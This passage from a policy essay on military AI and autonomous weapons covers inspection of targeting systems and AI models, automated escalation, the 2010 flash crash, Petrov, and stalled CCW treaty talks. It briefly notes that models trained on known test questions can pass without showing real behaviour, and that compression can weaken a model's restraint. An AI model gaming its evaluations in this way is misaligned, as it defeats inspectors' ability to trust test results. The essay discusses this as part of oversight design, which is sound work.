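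None of this repeals Directive 3000.09. Many of the command's drones will probably need no senior review, since a drone that a pilot steers by remote control isn't an autonomous weapon. The greater risk is that the reviewers won't be able to keep up. Suppose the three senior officials can properly examine two systems a month, or 24 a year. If the command sends them 60 in a year, 36 will still be waiting at the end of it. The officials could shorten each review or ask for more waivers, and developers could describe more of their designs as semi-autonomous. Officers with too many targets to approve face similar pressures.

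The testers also have less capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational testing to 46 people, about half its former size. A command whose success depends on fielding drones quickly shouldn't be the only body that decides whether they are ready.

### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector of a weapon or a targeting program should begin with its objectives. For the scoring formula described earlier, these are the weight on civilian deaths and the values given to targets, along with the names of the people who chose them. For Arkin's governor, they include the order in which the program tries its weapons. For a language model, the inspector needs the written principles, examples of the replies that training rewarded, and any standing instructions the military adds. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,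 reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy "military-tuned" versions of leading models. Tuning can change a model's priorities, so an inspector who saw only the supplier's original principles might not know the priorities of the deployed model.

The inspector also needs to know where the training data came from, how old it is and who labelled it. A random sample is good for finding careless work. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, an inspector who checks 60 of them has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If 1 percent are wrong, the chance falls to about 45 percent, even though a set of a million pictures would then contain 10,000 wrong labels. No sample can reveal the pictures that developers left out, so to discover a gap like the one in the Gospel's data, the inspector would have to ask what the analysts discarded.

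Test results should include every run, not only the best ones, and count errors near civilians separately. The tests must use the version that soldiers will receive, because compressing a model can weaken its restraint. An inspector should keep some tests secret, because developers who know all the questions can train the model until it passes them, and the results then show little about how it handles anything else. Results are also easier to interpret if the inspector can see intermediate steps, as DARPA wants its own testers to.

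Finally, an inspector needs a record of every change after approval, including new data, new thresholds and waivers. Checking that record against the machine is fairly simple. A standard program can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's file, and changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. A technician at a drone base could compare the installed model's fingerprint with the one on the approval certificate in a few seconds. A mismatch would show that nobody had approved the installed version, though not that it was dangerous.

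No single organisation is likely to hold all the records an inspector needs. The supplier knows how it trained the original model and may regard the details as trade secrets. The military knows how it tuned the model, what happened in classified tests and how officers use it. An inspector therefore needs a security clearance and a legal right to see both sets of records. The inspector should work for neither the supplier nor the command that wants the system.

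The inspector must also be able to stop a system from entering service, or at least require a named official to put any decision to overrule the objection in writing. Otherwise a commander in a hurry can disregard the inspector's report, as users of the targeting system reportedly disregarded its warning about old data before the strike on Minab.

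## Whether rival states can agree to keep people in the decision

A government can let its own inspectors examine its weapons but will rarely let a rival's inspectors do so, so each side may fear that the other has already removed its officers from the decision. The forecast that people will be pushed out of the decision depends on that fear. This outcome is less certain because both sides have a reason of their own to hold back from removing people, since automated forces could start or widen a war that neither government chose.

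### Wars that nobody chose

An accidental missile launch could start an escalating exchange between two navies in the same strait if each has a system that answers any attack with 50% more force. If every reply takes two seconds, the tenth comes 20 seconds after the accident and consists of about 58 missiles. If officers spend an hour on each reply, the exchange takes ten hours to reach that point, and either government can call it off in that time.

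The exchange grows because of the rule, not the speed. If each system answered with half the force it had received, the exchange would die out within seconds. Speed is dangerous because it leaves people no time to notice that the rule is bad.

Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a state afraid of losing a very fast war has more reason to strike first in a crisis. Its rival can work this out and may strike even earlier. Neither can see how the other has programmed its weapons, so neither knows what a warning shot would set off. Horowitz based this on deterrence theory and the history of older weapons, since no two largely automated forces had fought each other. Commanders also dislike weapons they can't predict, which tends to reduce this danger.

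*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reports on a wargame in which players with automated forces changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. It also reports that the speed of those weapons led to escalation the players hadn't intended. A wargame can show that this is possible but not how likely it is, especially since the players knew that nobody would die.

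Unmanned weapons can also make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate when the drone had no crew. He could cancel the strike because a person still controlled it. A system programmed to hit any battery that fired on American aircraft would have retaliated before he could intervene.

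### The crash of 2010

Financial markets provide a real case of machines reacting to machines. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, together worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report published that September by the two American market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

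High-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If the firms passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, although no new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

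An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised and began to recover. Regulators later introduced five-minute pauses for any major share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

The crash supports the fear that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, even when each program does what its owner asked. It is less helpful as a model for the remedy, because an exchange can stop all its traders at once and no one has that authority over two navies. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a ship. Pausing alone is also more dangerous for a ship, which may be sunk, than for a trader, who may lose money.

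### Petrov's few minutes

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the satellites used to detect American missile launches. The computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a surprise attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

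Petrov, whom people often cite as proof that a person must stay in the loop, couldn't launch anything. He reported to officers who would have had to alert the country's leaders, so a mistake by him might not have started a war. He also had several minutes to decide, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. A ship's crew with six seconds to respond would not have had time to reason as he did.

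Engineers could also have turned Petrov's reasoning into a rule that treats a report of fewer than 20 missiles as a fault unless radar confirms it. Nobody had written that rule, but Petrov thought of it when it was needed. His case is good evidence that people sometimes notice what designers missed, but not of how often they do, since he is famous because he was right. People also misinterpret a machine's data, as the sailor on the Vincennes did when he reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

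### Promises about nuclear weapons

Rival states have come closest to agreeing on the decision that worries them most, the use of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over that decision. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty, and it neither defines control nor provides for inspections. A president who orders a launch because software has wrongly reported an attack would still count as being in control under its terms. The statement covers only nuclear weapons.

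The promise was easy to make because neither leader had much to gain by breaking it. A government that let a machine launch its nuclear weapons would risk destruction through its own software error, whatever its rival did. The Soviet Union reached a similar conclusion without an agreement. It considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after its leaders had died, but built Perimeter, which left the final step to officers in a bunker. Each side can therefore keep people in this decision without checking that the other does. A drone commander lacks this reason to keep his reviewers if he thinks they will make him lose the battle.

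### Declarations and votes

The most widely endorsed commitments are also the least demanding. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. Their commitments include reviewing the legality of weapons, training users to avoid automation bias, and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't require a person to approve an attack, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

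The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed. A government that declines to sign a text may still accept some of its content. The Seoul text included human control over nuclear weapons, and Xi affirmed that principle in Lima two months after China declined to endorse the text.

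Support at the United Nations has been much steadier. The table lists the votes on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding over time. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the 2025 text called on states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". In 2026 the committee asked states to move on to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents that year as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

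Most governments would therefore accept negotiations. But Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the forecast concerns a few states with advanced weapons and dangerous rivals. The votes of states that have neither are weak evidence of whether those few can restrain each other.

### What happened in Geneva

Treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their previous review conference, in 2021, Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules, as The Japan Times (2021) reported.

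The expert group's report of September 2026 was therefore an achievement. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years, according to the United Nations transcript. The report describes the weapons and covers the law that applies to them, human judgment and control, ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute.

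Even the agreed approach doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At an earlier consultation, in den Bosch had asked whether people could exercise that control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, a commander who limits where and for how long a weapon may search is exercising some of that control. A treaty that accepted this could cover a ship's automatic gun without banning it, but it would also let a state claim that loose limits were enough control.

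At the meeting where in den Bosch presented his report, Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to help armies comply with the law. China welcomed the report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China had described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would change little.

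The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had drafted a mandate for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

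*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Supporters of a treaty kept weakening the text, hoping that Russia and the United States would agree to it.

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
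| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write this instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them.

Magnus Løvold wants a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting is partly second-hand, but AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition. JURIST names both Russia and the United States, which preferred voluntary norms. Russia seems to have done most of the blocking on the final night, while the United States had already voted against negotiations in October. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear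 and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The decision postpones the question of a treaty by at least two years, and any party can still block one at the end. That supports the forecast's premise about rivals, but it doesn't prove that restraint is impossible, because a state may refuse a treaty and still keep its own officers in the decision.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No state could veto those talks, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they feared Russia. States can evidently give up a weapon for decades while a rival keeps it, but want it back when the rival looks more dangerous.

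A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of what happened in Gaza and Iran, where software proposed targets and people approved them.

### What a rival can't see

If the governments agreed that a person must approve every attack, each would have to find out whether the other side was complying.

Inspectors under nuclear treaties could count missiles, which are large and take years to build. A drone that waits for its pilot's approval can have the same body, camera, engine and warhead as one that doesn't. An inspector might spend a week confirming that 200 drones all require approval, and a technician could install different software that evening. The owner may have a good reason to keep autonomous software ready, since jamming can cut the link to the pilot.

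Letting the rival's inspector read the software wouldn't solve this, and it could make the weapon useless, because someone who knows how the weapon recognises a launcher also knows how to disguise one.

Observers can learn a little more from how weapons behave in combat. If fifty drones change course a tenth of a second after a decoy appears, people are not steering them. But a slow response does not prove that a person made the decision, because engineers can program a machine to wait five seconds. Even when a person did approve a strike, observers cannot tell whether that person looked at the target first, and some of the Israeli officers who used Lavender said they did not.

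Neither side can therefore be confident that the other is complying. In the version of the race where both could safely hold back, each side will do so only if it expects the other to.

### Evidence after an attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who favour a ban, proposed a way around the problem in 2013. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and when they gave the order. The state would hand over only a digital fingerprint of the record, of the kind used to identify a version of an AI model. If somebody later suspected that a machine had acted alone, the state would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint.

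The state keeps its secrets unless there is an accusation. The record would show how long the operator spent on the decision, so a 20-second approval would be visible. But the fingerprint only proves that nobody altered the record afterwards, and a government could invent an operator before calculating the fingerprint. Faking thousands of records that agree with radio traffic, satellite pictures and the memories of its own soldiers would be much harder than faking one. The records are therefore better at exposing a general practice than a single case of cheating, and they help only if the state agrees to open them after an attack that may have been a crime.

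### Limits that leave traces

Limits on what autonomous weapons may target are easier to check than a requirement that a person take part in the decision. If a state broke the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, there would be victims, wreckage and often video. Investigators could start from that evidence, though they would still have to establish that no pilot chose the target.

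Hardware can make such a limit firmer. A software change alone can't enable a weapon that only homes in on radar signals, such as Harpy, to target people on foot. It would need a different sensor, which an inspector could find. Small drones with cameras, which armies are buying in the largest numbers, are harder to limit this way because the same camera can be used to recognise a tank or a person.

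In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, although the ban came with no inspections. Armies could do without those lasers, but many think they need autonomous drones, which may make the drones harder to ban.

### Pauses and telephones

Some restraints protect a state even if its rival ignores them. Each navy in the strait could set its systems to stop after two replies until a person lets them continue. The exchange would then end after about 13 missiles, including the stray one, instead of the 171 fired by the tenth reply. If only one navy did this, the exchange would still end sooner than it would with no limit.

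A pause like this would be fatal if it applied to a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because an attacker would fire more than two. It makes more sense for strikes on the ship or battery that fired. A crew can leave its defences on automatic and still require an officer's order before striking back. The enemy may fire again while the officer decides, but the defences can keep shooting down incoming missiles. Governments wouldn't need a treaty to adopt this rule, though they would gain more from it if they told each other about it.

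Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested something similar for peacetime in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the one the American and Soviet navies made in 1972 to stop their ships from harassing each other. It could set out how such vehicles should behave near foreign forces. A navy could judge a rival's unmanned boats by their movements, as it does with crewed ships, without inspecting how they work. The agreement would matter less in wartime, when each side would have reasons to deceive the other.

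Hotlines have the same weakness, and they are far too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts 20 seconds. They can help in the hour that follows, when a government has to decide whether the first missile was an accident, but only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If that happened after an accidental launch, the officers deciding whether to end the pause would have to guess what the other side had intended.
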